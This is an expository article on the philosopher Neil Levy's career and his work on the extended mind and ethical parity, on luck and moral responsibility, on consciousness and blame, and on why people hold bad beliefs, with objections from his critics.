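# Neil Levy: his career and his work on responsibility, neuroethics, belief and AI

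## Career, the journal Neuroethics and the 2007 book

Neil Levy is a philosopher at Macquarie University in Sydney, with a second post at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in Oxford. He writes about free will, moral responsibility, the ethics of the mind sciences and, increasingly, why people believe what they do. He is known mainly for three claims: luck undermines moral responsibility; people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance; and bad beliefs come mostly from bad environments, not bad reasoning. He has recently written a little about AI, focusing much more on authorship, writing and reliance on tools than on catastrophe.

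### Career

Levy has two doctorates. In his University of Oxford profile, *Neil Levy*, he writes that he received the first in 1995 from Monash University in Melbourne, in continental philosophy (the mainly French and German tradition that includes Sartre and Heidegger). He received the second, on the metaphysics of free will, in 2006. Between the two, he published *Sartre* (2001) and *Moral Relativism: A Short Introduction* (2002), both listed by Simon & Schuster.

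From 2002 to 2009 he was a research fellow at the University of Melbourne's Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics, and from 2006 he also worked part-time at the Uehiro Centre. In 2010 he became head of neuroethics at the Florey, a brain research institute in Melbourne. According to Big Questions Online's *Neil Levy*, a biography from those years, he also directed research at the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics. He took up his chair in philosophy at Macquarie in 2015 and kept his Oxford affiliation. *Professor Neil Levy* (2018), a biography on the site of the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), gives his Oxford title as Senior Research Fellow. Cardiff University's *Neil Levy*, a contributor page on a blog whose archive runs to October 2025, still lists both affiliations. According to ACOLA, he had published more than 200 articles and chapters by 2018, and in 2009 he won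 the Australian Museum's Eureka award for research in ethics.

Levy defended his three best-known claims at length in *Hard Luck* (2011), *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) and *Bad Beliefs* (2022). His work on AI, from a 2019 report to the Expanding Autonomy project, is far smaller in volume.

### Some terms

Someone is morally responsible for an action if they deserve praise or blame for it. Causing something is not enough. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes the crash, but few people would blame the driver.

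Philosophers have long worried that nobody is free and responsible if earlier events, together with the laws of nature, settle everything that happens, including human choices. Compatibilists think people can still be free and responsible in that case, for instance because a choice can flow from the person's own reasons. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) agree that people are free and responsible, but think this requires that earlier events leave some choices unsettled. Levy thinks luck is a problem for both views.

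In philosophy, testimony means learning something by being told it, whether in speech, in writing or by implication. Most people know their date of birth only this way. Testimony matters most in Levy's later work on belief, which develops an earlier idea. In *Neuroethics*, Levy (2007) had already described human minds as built partly out of "other minds and the scaffolding of culture".

### The journal

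Neuroethics studies both the ethics of neuroscience and what neuroscience shows about ethics and agency. Levy was the founding editor-in-chief of the journal *Neuroethics*, which Springer launched in February 2008, and he wrote in his opening editorial that it would cover both subjects. In a passage reprinted in the blog notice *Focus* (2008), he compared the first with ordinary bioethics. Bioethicists ask whether cloning is permissible or when doctors should turn off a respirator, and neuroethicists ask the same sort of question about techniques from the sciences of the mind. He also wanted the journal to examine how new knowledge about the mind "illuminates traditional philosophical topics" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Neuroethics (journal)*), of which free will is the obvious example.

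The first issue included papers of each kind. UTCP's *Free access to the 1st issue of Neuroethics* (2008), a post on a University of Tokyo blog, lists papers by Martha Farah on what neuroscience implies for the moral status of brain-damaged patients and animals, Adina Roskies on brain imaging, and Julian Savulescu and Anders Sandberg on drugs that might strengthen love and marriage. Levy seems to have found the name a little narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with suggesting that the field should draw on cognitive science as a whole, since so much of what people know about the brain comes from outside neuroscience. In *Neuroethics*, a short article that shares its title with the book and the journal, Levy conceded that the philosophical half of the field has no sharp border with the wider trend of using data to address philosophical problems.

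Adrian Carter of Monash and Katrina Sifferd of Elmhurst University now edit the journal. Levy had stepped down by November 2021, when the International Neuroethics Society's *Publishing and Writing* (2021) introduced Sifferd as co-editor. He probably left earlier, because an older copy of the Wikipedia entry, with text from August 2019 or later, lists Hannah Maslen of Oxford as editor.

### The argument of *Neuroethics* (2007)

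In his 2007 book, published the year before the launch of Neuroethics, the journal he edited, Levy argued that psychiatric drugs, magnetic stimulation and similar techniques are not, as a class, different in kind from older ways of changing minds. He thought the dilemmas they raise are mostly "new versions of old problems", and called this position "somewhat deflationary". He allowed that some particular applications might be unprecedented, and wanted each judged on its merits.

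In *Augmentation, agency, and the spreading of the mental state*, Drayson and Clark ask why neuroethics exists when heart surgery has made enormous advances without anyone founding a discipline of "cardioethics". Levy challenges the usual answer, which is that the mind is in the brain, not the heart, so a surgeon or a pill that acts on the brain acts on the person.

He first borrows the extended mind thesis, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 claim that a mind can partly consist of things outside the skull. In their example, Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries, while Inga has an ordinary memory. Both hear of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, Otto looks it up in his notebook, and they both go. The notebook entry does for Otto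 what a stored memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that part of this belief was on paper.

Drayson and Clark answer the natural objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. By the same reasoning, one could say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, and nobody describes her that way. After enough practice, Otto simply uses the notebook, as Inga uses her memory.

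Levy took this over with a change. As Yoshida (2007), in *Seminar “Reading Levy's Neuroethics”*, reports from a reading group in Tokyo, he split the thesis into two claims:

- a philosophical one, that if we would call something cognitive were it inside the head, we should call it cognitive wherever it is;
- an empirical one, that things outside the brain and body do in fact play such roles.

Clark and Chalmers held that an external store counts as part of a person's mind only if it is constantly at hand, easy to consult and automatically trusted, and the person endorsed its contents at some earlier time. Levy did not want a test for what counts as mental. He treated the extended mind thesis as a heuristic, a way to make us less inclined to assume that the mind is confined to the skull.

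The thesis has determined opponents, and Levy spent a long part of his first chapter on them. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued that a mind which takes in notebooks, calculators and fingers is too mixed a bag for any science to study, because the things in it obey no common causal laws. Levy answered that they were wrong to assume that the mind is a single natural kind in the first place. Other critics held that a notebook contains no beliefs because nothing in it updates when the owner learns something new, whereas beliefs in the brain adjust to one another. That one seems to me the harder objection to shake off—

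Otto can hear that the museum has moved, and the old entry will sit there unchanged until he finds it and crosses it out.

Levy had a fallback position that matters more for the ethics than the extended mind thesis itself. Even if the critics are right that the mind stays in the head, it is still embedded, meaning that it relies heavily on its surroundings to get anything done. Levy thought this weaker view was enough, and he wrote two versions of his "ethical parity principle", one for each view. Heinrichs (2017) reproduces both in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*.

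On the strong version, the mind really does extend into the environment, and for that reason changing the external props people think with is, other things being equal, "ethically on a par with alterations of the brain". On the weak version the two are on a par only "to the precise extent to which" our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain carry over to changes in the environment around it. Levy accepted the strong version himself but rested the book's arguments on the weak one. (He also used "parity" for his general claim about new technologies and for the philosophical half of the extended mind thesis. Perring, in a 2008 review of *Neuroethics*, wished he had found another word.)

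### A drug and a notebook

A student with a poor memory could either take a pill that improves recall or carry a notebook. Many people feel uneasy about the pill but not about the notebook. If the strong version is true, that difference in feeling immediately needs a justification, because both are changes to the student's mind and the location of the change doesn't matter.

The weak version requires asking what the objection to the pill is. If the objection is that the pill gives the student an unfair advantage over classmates, the notebook gives an advantage too, and so does the electronic organiser in the version of the example that Yoshida discusses. Anyone who allows the organiser must either drop the complaint about unfairness or find some further difference between it and the pill, such as price or availability. If the objection is side effects, it does not apply to paper, which has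 none worth mentioning, and the pill may well be the worse choice. But the pill would be worse because of its risk, and the same reason would count against a risky device worn on the wrist.

Levy considered the standard objections to altering the brain in this way: that the result is inauthentic, that it turns the self into a mechanism, that it treats symptoms rather than causes, that it is cheating, and that it deepens inequality. Comparing new techniques with familiar practices can also make people stricter about the familiar ones. Someone who objects on privacy grounds to brain scans that reveal thoughts has the same reason to object when a stranger reads a diary. Levy suspected that fears about neuroscientific mind control apply "with at least equal force" to existing techniques, and perhaps more to what cognitive and social psychologists are discovering.

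### Is the outside really on a par with the inside?

Notebooks and brains differ in ways that seem to matter morally. Otto can close his notebook, copy it or buy another. He can read what is in it and decide, line by line, whether to rely on it. A drug or an electric current through the skull works without his agreeing to each step, and some changes to the brain are permanent.

Heinrichs turns this unease into an argument against the strong version, which does not follow from the extended mind thesis alone. It also needs the premise that everything which contributes to a mind has the same moral worth, and Heinrichs thinks this premise is false. A baseball player running to catch a high ball steers by the sight of it, so the ball plays a part in the player's thinking. Yet deflecting the ball breaks the rules of a game, while interfering with the player's visual cortex is probably criminal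 assault. Any moral worth a prop such as Otto's notebook has comes from the person who uses it, and that person would matter without it.

Heinrichs proposes that much depends on whether the user could replace the external aid. Pencil and paper are only tools for doing sums, since most people could add in their heads. Otto needs some external record, but photographs might serve as well as a notebook. As an extreme case, Heinrichs imagines a hearing implant, fitted in childhood, that surgeons could never replace. Damaging it would harm its owner as much as damaging a natural ear.

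This is a strong case against the strong version, but Heinrichs accepts that it does not refute the weak one. A defender of the weak version can agree that reversibility, consent and replaceability are all morally relevant, but will deny that they track the difference between interventions inside the brain and those outside it. For example, a stimulant that wears off by evening is easier to reverse than twelve years of schooling, and an advertisement designed to work below the viewer's notice raises a more serious problem of consent than a pill taken after a frank talk with a doctor.

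Bodily integrity is a harder case for Levy. Heinrichs points out that people protect one another's bodies as such, not only their ability to think, and a notebook has no claim to that protection. So at least one moral reason applies to the body but doesn't transfer to external objects. The weak version allows for such reasons, but this one means that the boundary between inner and outer matters more morally than Levy's rhetoric suggests. How much more depends on the case, since forced surgery violates the body but a tablet that an adult chooses to take does not.

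The drawback of this flexibility is that the weak version can't decide cases by itself. It requires people to apply their reasons consistently, but someone still has to supply those reasons and decide how much weight each deserves. It also makes the extended mind seem inessential, and Perring wondered why Levy had put such difficult metaphysics in the opening chapter when the later arguments hardly needed it.

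Drayson and Clark would resist that conclusion. They think it does matter whether the mind is extended or merely embedded, and they describe a group of people with Alzheimer's disease in St Louis who lived alone successfully although their test scores suggested that they could not. Visitors to their homes found labels on the doors, photographs with names attached, message centres, and pots and chequebooks left in plain view, which explained how they managed. If such a home is part of its owner's mind, moving that person to a hospital ward could be something like inflicting new brain damage. But the move is already wrong on the weak version, for much the same reason, because the person loses the ability to run a life, and that is a large part of what makes brain damage bad. Yoshida reports that at the Tokyo seminar a Professor Nobuhara had also questioned whether the distinction matters if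 the ethical conclusion is the same.

Levy defended the principle again in a 2013 talk in Padua, *Defending Parity*. The question is still debated in the journal he founded, where *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis* (Buller, 2025) examines the assumption that direct interventions in the brain threaten the mind in a way that persuasion and ordinary manipulation do not.

### Free will in the 2007 book

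The chapter on free will relates less to parity than to what Levy wrote next. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and the psychologist Daniel Wegner had both argued from experiments that conscious will does not control action in the way people suppose. According to Perring, Levy accepted that a decision need not be a conscious process but denied that this settles the question of responsibility. He argued that consciousness still matters for praise and blame because conscious deliberation is usually better than unconscious deliberation and more likely to express who the person really is. He also argued that psychopaths, who cannot grasp the moral harm they do, and people with Tourette syndrome have reduced responsibility for some of their actions.

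Perring found these arguments interesting but quick, and noted that the central one is philosophical and did not need Libet or Wegner. Levy returned to the link between consciousness and blame in a book seven years later, after writing one on luck.

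## Why luck and lack of awareness undermine responsibility

In *Hard Luck* (2011), Levy argued that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything. Philosophers who reach that conclusion have often blamed determinism, the idea that earlier events settle every choice. Levy blames luck instead. Bailey's review of the book, also titled *Hard Luck*, quotes his summary: "It is not ontology that rules out free will, it is luck." Levy thinks that, without luck, people could be free in a deterministic world and also in one with a modest amount of chance.

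When Levy denies that people are responsible for their bad acts, he means that they don't deserve worse treatment than others simply for having done them, whatever good or harm the treatment does. So he can accept locking up a violent man to protect his neighbours, but not the idea that the man deserves to suffer.

### What counts as luck

Many writers on this subject use "luck" to mean any lack of control. That is too broad, since nobody controls the sunrise and nobody is lucky that it happens. On Levy's definition, an event is lucky (or unlucky) for someone if:

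- it matters to her;
- she lacks direct control over it, meaning that there is no simple action which she knows would very probably bring it about;
- it is chancy, meaning that it fails to happen in a large enough share of the possible situations that differ only trivially from the actual one.

How large the share must be depends on the stakes. A patient who survives an operation that kills one person in ten can call herself lucky, but someone who catches a bus they had a one-in-ten chance of missing hardly can.

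Levy (2019) compares three reckless drivers in *Putting the Luck Back Into Moral Luck* to show why chanciness matters. Frog speeds round a blind corner and hits a cyclist. Toad drives just as badly and misses a pedestrian by inches. Newt races down a high street on the morning of a parade and injures someone. None of them controls whether they hit anybody, but only Frog is unlucky to have done so, because driving like Newt can be expected to injure someone.

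This test doesn't work for every trait a person is born with. A person may be unlucky to be born with a severe disability even if she could not have existed without it. For such cases Levy replaces the third condition with a comparison between people. A trait is a matter of "non-chancy" luck if it matters to the person, lies outside her direct control and is uncommon in the relevant group. In *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, Hill repeats Levy's illustration: a baby born in a Western country with an IQ of 85 or lower is unlucky compared with other babies there, but nobody is lucky to be cleverer than Levy's dog, because almost everybody is.

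### The luck pincer

Levy's main argument, the "luck pincer", uses two kinds of luck. Constitutive luck is luck in the traits and dispositions that make a person who she is. Present luck is luck in the circumstances at or near the moment of action, including her mood, where her attention wanders and what happens to come to mind. The argument runs as follows:

1. When someone does something morally significant, either her traits and values settle what she does or they leave it open.
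2. If they settle it, her action expresses traits she did not choose, and is subject to constitutive luck.
3. If they leave it open, something about the moment tips the balance, and her action is subject to present luck.
4. She may have reshaped her traits over the years, but she did this through earlier actions, and the same steps apply to each of those.
5. Both kinds of luck take away responsibility, so she is not responsible.

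Suppose Ana, an accountant, discovers that her firm has overcharged a client, and says nothing. Perhaps she has always been timid and would have kept quiet on any ordinary day. In that case her silence comes from a temperament she owes to her genes and childhood. Or perhaps she was close to speaking up, but she had slept badly, her manager walked in telling a joke, and she didn't think of what the money meant to the client until that evening. On a slightly different day she would have reported it. Both explanations are probably partly true.

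Levy writes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), that "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". This applies to the natural objection that Ana is a grown woman who has had twenty years to work on her timidity, and could have practised speaking up when little was at stake. Whether she did so depended on how much she cared about her character at twenty-five, and on whether a friend happened to suggest it.

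Luck at the moment of choice is a problem for libertarians, because their view requires some choices that nothing earlier settles. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined God winding the world back to just before such a choice and letting it run again. In some replays Ana speaks up and in others she doesn't, although she is exactly the same person with the same reasons each time. Nothing about her explains the difference, so it looks like luck. A libertarian could say that the choice is almost determined, which would leave little room for luck. According to Bailey, Levy replies that this would also leave too little of the open alternatives that libertarians wanted.

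Compatibilists don't think responsibility requires such choices, but many of them care how a person came by her values. They would not hold someone responsible for a generous act if neuroscientists had engineered the generosity. Levy replies that an ordinary upbringing is like the engineering in the relevant ways: it matters to the person, she doesn't control it, and it could have gone differently. If the compatibilist answers that ordinary people later make their values their own, step 4 applies. In an earlier paper, *Luck and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, Levy accepted that present luck is a smaller problem for compatibilists than for libertarians, but argued that it still defeats this answer.

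Alfred Mele pressed the problem of present luck against libertarians in 2006 and offered them a solution. After Levy extended the problem to compatibilists, Mele returned to it in *Libertarianism, Compatibilism, and Luck* (2015), which examines how similar the problem is for the two groups. One difference helps compatibilists. In a determined world, Ana's character and situation together do explain her silence, and the luck lies only in how easily her situation could have been different. Anyone who responds to reasons will act differently in different situations, so some of this sensitivity is harmless. Sensitivity to a manager's joke is harder to defend, and Levy needs only cases like that one for his argument.

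### What a person could have known

Some compatibilists ignore a person's history and ask only whether the act shows ill will or comes from desires she identifies with. Levy objects that to be responsible, a person must also understand how the outcome depends on what she does and why it matters, unless her ignorance is itself her fault. A sixteenth-century surgeon who killed a patient by operating with unwashed hands was not to blame, because nobody could have expected him to know about germs.

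Levy thinks ignorance is a person's own fault only if it goes back to a moment when she freely passed up a chance to know better, and that such moments are rare. Garrett (2013), in a review also titled *Hard Luck*, discusses Levy's example of a grandfather who leaves unopened a letter warning him not to give a child peanut butter, and then gives her some. If nobody told him the letter was important, he may have had no good reason to open it at once. If somebody did, and he judged that he should read it but didn't, he acted against his own judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. Levy argues that akrasia happens either because something overwhelms a person's self-control or through bad present luck, so the grandfather is not responsible in that case either.

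Levy applies the same reasoning to people with bad values. Someone who sincerely holds a mistaken moral view and acts on it may be behaving reasonably given his beliefs. Levy thinks it is unfair to expect him to act on reasons he can't see.

Garrett objects that people knowingly pass up chances to learn things all the time. A man who throws a letter on the table and tells himself he'll read it later, for example, knows that letters contain information. This seems right, but the objection is less convincing when applied to moral outlooks, since people seldom get such a clear signal that their values need checking.

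Robert Hartman, the most persistent critic of the pincer, makes a different objection, which Hill endorses. He argues that if ignorance is what excuses people, luck is superfluous. The surgeon's case supports this. He would be just as innocent if no one could ever have discovered germs, but his ignorance would then not be bad luck by Levy's definition.

### Is luck really what excuses?

In *In Defense of Moral Luck* (2017), Hartman describes Jane, who grew up in a family of thieves, approves of what she has become, and steals a neighbour's wallet. She has direct control over the theft because she knows she need only reach out and take the wallet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the pincer as an argument that luck undermines control. If that were the whole argument, Jane would be a counterexample.

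Levy replies that he never claimed this. He agrees that Jane controls what she does, but holds that she is not responsible because she is unlucky to be the sort of person who does it. In his view, that kind of luck undermines responsibility directly, without first taking away control. This answers Hartman's example but leaves open why luck removes responsibility. Levy says that he has no response to that question except to point to clear cases and common intuitions. (Hill quotes only the first half of that sentence, which makes the admission sound worse than it is.) Levy adds that nobody can explain why lack of control excuses people either. He may be right, but almost everyone agrees that lack of control excuses, whereas plenty of people who know all about Jane's family will still blame her, so the intuition Levy relies on is weaker.

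Hartman also argued that if determinism doesn't threaten responsibility, as Levy believes, then luck can't threaten it in a determined world, because everything lucky there is just part of the determined process. Levy has a much stronger reply to this argument, which is that psychosis in a determined world is also part of the process, yet it can still excuse people.

Hill thinks both halves of the pincer fail even on Levy's own definition of luck. Suppose a man comes across a stranger who urgently needs a doctor. Nobody else is around, and he calls an ambulance. Almost any morally competent person would do the same, so his decision is not chancy, and the empathy behind it is too common to count as luck. Levy had already answered a similar example of Hartman's. He said that if enough people would have done the same, the person deserves no praise, and if few would have, the trait behind the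 act is uncommon and therefore lucky.

Hill rejects the first part of this answer, and it looks worse when applied to blame. Nearly everyone in a society may share some cruel attitude. By Levy's test, the attitude is not unlucky for any of them when they are compared with their neighbours, yet it would be strange to conclude that they deserve no blame merely because the wrong was common. Levy can compare them with people in other periods instead, as he must for the surgeon, but then the result depends heavily on which group he chooses.

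Levy also relies on a requirement that Bailey found mostly in the footnotes. A person is responsible for doing something only if she is responsible for doing it *rather than* something else, so if luck explains why she did one rather than the other, she isn't responsible at all. Garrett imagines giving a dollar to one stranger in a crowded street with no idea why he picked that one, and thinks he would still be responsible for giving. This example doesn't refute the requirement, because the contrast that matters morally is between giving and not giving, and he may be able to explain why he gave.

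Hill gives a better example, in which Ginny makes a large donation after happening to pass a charity's advertisement. In thirty per cent of the close possible situations, she doesn't donate. So luck helps explain why she gave rather than kept her money, but she also gave because she wants people to have clean drinking water. Hill allows that she may deserve less praise than someone who would have given in ninety-five per cent of those situations, but it is hard to see why she should deserve none.

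Levy is most persuasive when he argues that small advantages from luck tend to grow. He is responding to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had compared life to a marathon, in which a small head start makes no difference by the end. Levy's example is professional hockey, where about 40 per cent of players were born in the first three months of the year and only 10 per cent in the last three, because youth leagues group children by calendar year. The older children in each group are a little bigger, win more, and so get more encouragement. Levy thinks moral traits develop in the same way, and notes that the ability to resist temptation is correlated with social class.

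Dennett's answer, as Hill reports it, is that moral development is more like learning a first language than running a race, because nearly everybody reaches much the same level in the end. If he is right, the hockey figures support reducing a good deal of blame, especially for people who had a poor start, but not abolishing it. Hartman, in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, likewise denies that fairness requires responsibility to be entirely free of luck.

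### Being conscious of what one is doing

Levy argued in *Hard Luck* that luck leaves nobody responsible for anything, and he still held this view when he wrote *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), which asks whether responsibility requires consciousness. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, explains that Levy was now looking only for a necessary condition for responsibility, one that would hold whatever the truth about luck. Levy expected this to be easier to establish than the view that luck excuses everyone, and hoped that fewer people would be unjustly blamed as a result. Readers can therefore accept everything in the later book even if they reject the luck pincer. The book is also useful to those who accept the pincer, since Levy thinks that what people do consciously is a better guide to their values and to what they will do next.

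Levy's consciousness thesis requires that people be conscious of the facts that give an action its moral significance, but not that they have a vivid inner experience. In his sense, a person is conscious of something if she could easily bring it to mind given ordinary cues, without a leading question, and if it is actively shaping what she thinks or does. She need not know everything that moves her, only what makes the act good or bad as she understands it. Garrett (2014), in a review titled *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, repeats Levy's example of a donor who deserves no praise for putting money in a good cause's collection box because she mistook it for the "People for Cannibalism" box.

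Levy's argument for the thesis depends on the global workspace theory of consciousness, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the mind contains many specialised systems, such as those for planning, speech and memory, which do much of their work separately. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to these systems, so that they can all use it.

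A person's values are spread around the mind in the same way. If she is about to do something that conflicts with her loyalty to a friend, her belief in fairness and her plans for next year, the conflict can be detected only if information about the act reaches all of these attitudes. Levy thinks only broadcasting allows this. A process that stays local, however sophisticated, can't be checked against everything the person cares about.

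### Kenneth Parks

On 24 May 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, got up from his couch, drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, choked his father-in-law unconscious, and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. His defence was that he had been sleepwalking. He and many of his relatives had a history of it, and two overnight recordings showed that his sleep was abnormal. The jury acquitted him of murder, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

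Caruso describes a less terrible case of someone acting while asleep, which Levy also used. A woman who had taken a sleeping pill got out of bed, logged on to her computer and sent three emails in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks, and she remembered nothing about it. Levy explains such behaviour by "action scripts", chains of movements practised so often that each one triggers the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. A script can respond to a bend in the road but not to things that were never part of the practice, and Parks did not respond when his mother-in-law begged him to stop.

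Levy then argues that Parks is not responsible on either of the leading accounts of responsibility. On one, people are responsible for what expresses their real selves. The fact that Parks was stabbing an innocent woman never reached his beliefs, commitments and goals, so the stabbing did not express them. On the other, people are responsible for what they control, in the sense that they would recognise a sensible range of reasons for acting differently and act on some of them. Parks was far from having this control, because the script he was following continued through his victim's pleas.

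### Bias and the real self

Few people would blame a sleepwalker, but Levy's thesis is more controversial when the person is awake. His main example here is an experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), who asked people to choose between a man and a woman for the post of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and the experimenters varied which was which. Participants said that the job needed whichever of these qualities the man had. They preferred him in both cases and believed that they were judging on merit.

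Levy accepts that such a choice is sexist, but denies that people are directly responsible for the sexism if noticing it would have led them to reject the choice. They consciously weighed the made-up reason about qualifications against their values, but not their preference for a man.

Nomy Arpaly and Angela Smith, the opponents Levy has most in mind, think people can be responsible for acting on attitudes they are not aware of. Smith holds that responsibility depends on whether the act expresses who the person is. A man who forgets a close friend's birthday didn't decide to forget it or know that he was forgetting it, but the friend may still be right to feel hurt if the lapse shows how little the man cares.

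Levy answers that who someone is depends on her whole set of attitudes, so an attitude doesn't represent her if it was never checked against the others and would have been rejected if it had been. He also thinks many implicit attitudes have too little content to deserve blame. An association between men and careers, for example, may be closer to a crude statistic than to contempt for women.

In another review, *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, Timmerman and Clancy (2015) reply that many unconscious attitudes are available for checking even if nobody has checked them. A man who cared enough about equality would have looked for his own sexism, and if he never has, perhaps it doesn't conflict with his other attitudes. They also describe a man who always pursues his own interests and ignores everyone else's, but has never reflected on why. His attitudes are hardly neutral statistics,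 and he is a problem for Levy because he might well not care if someone pointed out his selfishness. The police-chief example is persuasive because the participants are supposed to hold values that conflict with what they did. Where there is no conflict, Levy has to say that an attitude belongs to a person only once it has been consciously checked, which is much less obvious.

Levy treats a person's evaluative outlook as consisting of "personal-level" attitudes. Garrett suspects that Levy has assumed that only these attitudes are the person's own, and can't see why the rest should not count too, since people also digest food without being aware of it and digestion is still something they do.

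### Negligence and hurry

The legal philosopher Patterson (2015) objects in the review *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* that Levy's thesis would make much of the law immoral. If someone forgets to shut the gate and her aggressive dog bites the child next door, courts hold her liable even though she didn't know the gate was open. Patterson says this is because she was in the best position to prevent the harm. But that is a good reason to make her pay the child's medical bills even if she deserves no blame, and Levy's thesis is about blame. Levy also limits the thesis to direct responsibility, so an owner who had knowingly put off repairing a faulty latch might be responsible through that earlier choice.

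Patterson's other example, in which a parent forgets a child in a hot car and the child dies, is harder to deal with. Criminal punishment expresses blame, and Levy would have to say that the parent deserves no blame unless an earlier conscious failure led to the lapse. Many people who have thought about these cases would agree with him, but his view departs from the law as Patterson describes it.

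Gregg Caruso objects to Levy's view from the opposite side. He argues that unconscious influences are so common that, if responsibility requires consciousness, people are responsible for very little. Levy's reply depends on what people are unaware of. In a 1973 experiment, students at a Princeton seminary walked across campus to give a talk and passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and moaning. Of those told to hurry, 10 per cent stopped to help, against 63 per cent of those under no time pressure. The students may not have realised how much the hurry affected them. But Levy thinks they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help, so they could weigh that against their values, unlike the people choosing a police chief. This reply works only if the hurried students noticed that the man was in trouble.

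## Why good reasoners hold bad beliefs

In *Hard Luck*, Levy argued that it is unfair to expect people to act on reasons they can't see. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), he asks why so many people reject vaccines, evolution or the evidence that humans are warming the climate, when the reasons to accept them seem clear. He argues that most of these people reason well from misleading evidence. He had begun a book giving the more obvious explanation, that they think badly, but he changed his mind during the pandemic lockdowns.

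A belief is bad in Levy's sense if it is unjustified and conflicts with the view of the people best placed to know, such as climate scientists on the climate or historians on the Holocaust. The contrary evidence, or at least the fact that the experts disagree with the belief, must also be publicly available. A belief can be false without being bad. Levy is an atheist, but he doesn't count belief in God as bad, because he thinks a thoughtful person who knows the arguments can reasonably arrive at it.

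"Unjustified" here means that the evidence as a whole counts against the belief, though the evidence a particular person has come across may still support it. Levy compares such a person to a tourist who correctly reads a map from the tourist office but gets lost because pranksters have tampered with it.

### Ignorance and motivated reasoning

A common explanation of bad beliefs is that people lack information. Levy accepts this for myths such as the claim that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, but not for bad beliefs about climate change. People who do well on a test of basic scientific literacy are more often correct on uncontroversial questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. This pattern disappears on climate change among Americans on the political right, and on evolution among the more religious.

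Another explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people who dislike a conclusion look harder for ways to reject it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave people a small table of figures. Some had to work out whether a skin cream helped with a rash, and others, using the same numbers, whether a ban on carrying concealed guns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, but on guns they were more politically divided than people who were bad with numbers. Kahan argues that this happens because people protect the identity they share with their group, and clever people are better at doing so.

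Levy objects that this doesn't fit other bad beliefs. Before the pandemic, distrust of vaccines did not follow group identity, and neither did opposition to genetically modified food. He also doubts that climate science inherently threatens conservatives. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to tackle the greenhouse effect. The American right also supports at least $20 billion a year in fossil fuel subsidies, even though it objects that climate policy interferes with the market.

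Levy says none of this is decisive, and it leaves Kahan's experiment unexplained. The task was to work out what a table showed. Someone with settled views about guns may have good reason to distrust a table that contradicts them, but it is hard to see why trusting the right people would make a numerate person worse at reading it.

### Learning without understanding

Levy's own explanation begins with how people learn. *Culturing Belief* (2022), the book's second chapter, describes how people who lived on corn developed pellagra after the crop spread from the Americas to southern Europe and later became a staple in the southern United States. The disease starts in the skin and can end in dementia and death. Doctors suspected that the corn was contaminated, and they didn't find the real cause, a lack of niacin, until the 1910s.

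Indigenous Americans had relied on corn for centuries but seldom got pellagra, because they cooked it with wood ash, lime or ground seashells, which releases the niacin. They had no concept of niacin, and when asked about the ash, they often said only that it was their custom. A sceptical cook who thought for herself and left out this apparently pointless step might have made her family very ill.

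Levy thinks humans are adapted to learn in this way. In a 1993 experiment, Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake held tines down, so that many of the sweets slipped through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better, while the children tended to copy what they had seen. Later experiments found that children are selective about what they copy. After watching an adult switch on a light with her head, children often used their heads too, but much less often if the adult's hands had been full. They seem to copy the odd parts of an action when they think the adult meant to do it that way.

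Levy argues that scientists depend on one another just as heavily. A scientist who followed the Royal Society's motto, "take nobody's word for it", would get very little done. Few neuroscientists can repair a brain scanner, for example. Someone who studies ancient climates may need glaciologists to interpret some of her data, and she uses computers and mathematical tools that she couldn't have built and doesn't fully understand.

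### Other people's opinions as evidence

Levy argues that copying is rational as well as useful. His argument relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good one's evidence or reasoning is. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Neither has learned anything new about the prices, but each now has reason to think she may have made a mistake.

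Levy extends the term to cover recommendations. A friend's recommendation of a restaurant is evidence that the friend has evidence about the food. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes pointed out that this usage is unusual, and Levy defended it in *Response to Commentators*, his reply to a symposium on the book.

His example there is a conservative who dismisses climate change. Her friends dismiss it too, and so do the politicians and news programmes she trusts. She has good reason to believe that those sources have heard from real experts. If people around her began to doubt this view, she would become less confident in it. A liberal who accepts climate change without having read a paper on atmospheric physics has usually also relied on sources she trusts, though her sources are better.

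Levy also cites experiments on how easily opinions change. Before a Swedish general election, researchers asked members of the public to mark how far they agreed with various policies on a 100-millimetre line. They secretly moved some of the marks, typically by about 36 millimetres, and asked people to explain their answers. People noticed only 22 per cent of the changes, and more than 90 per cent of them defended at least one opinion they had not given. Those who said they were politically engaged were no better at noticing. Levy concludes that many beliefs are "shallow". He argues that people store less of an opinion than they suppose, and work out what they think partly from cues, including what they seem to have said before.

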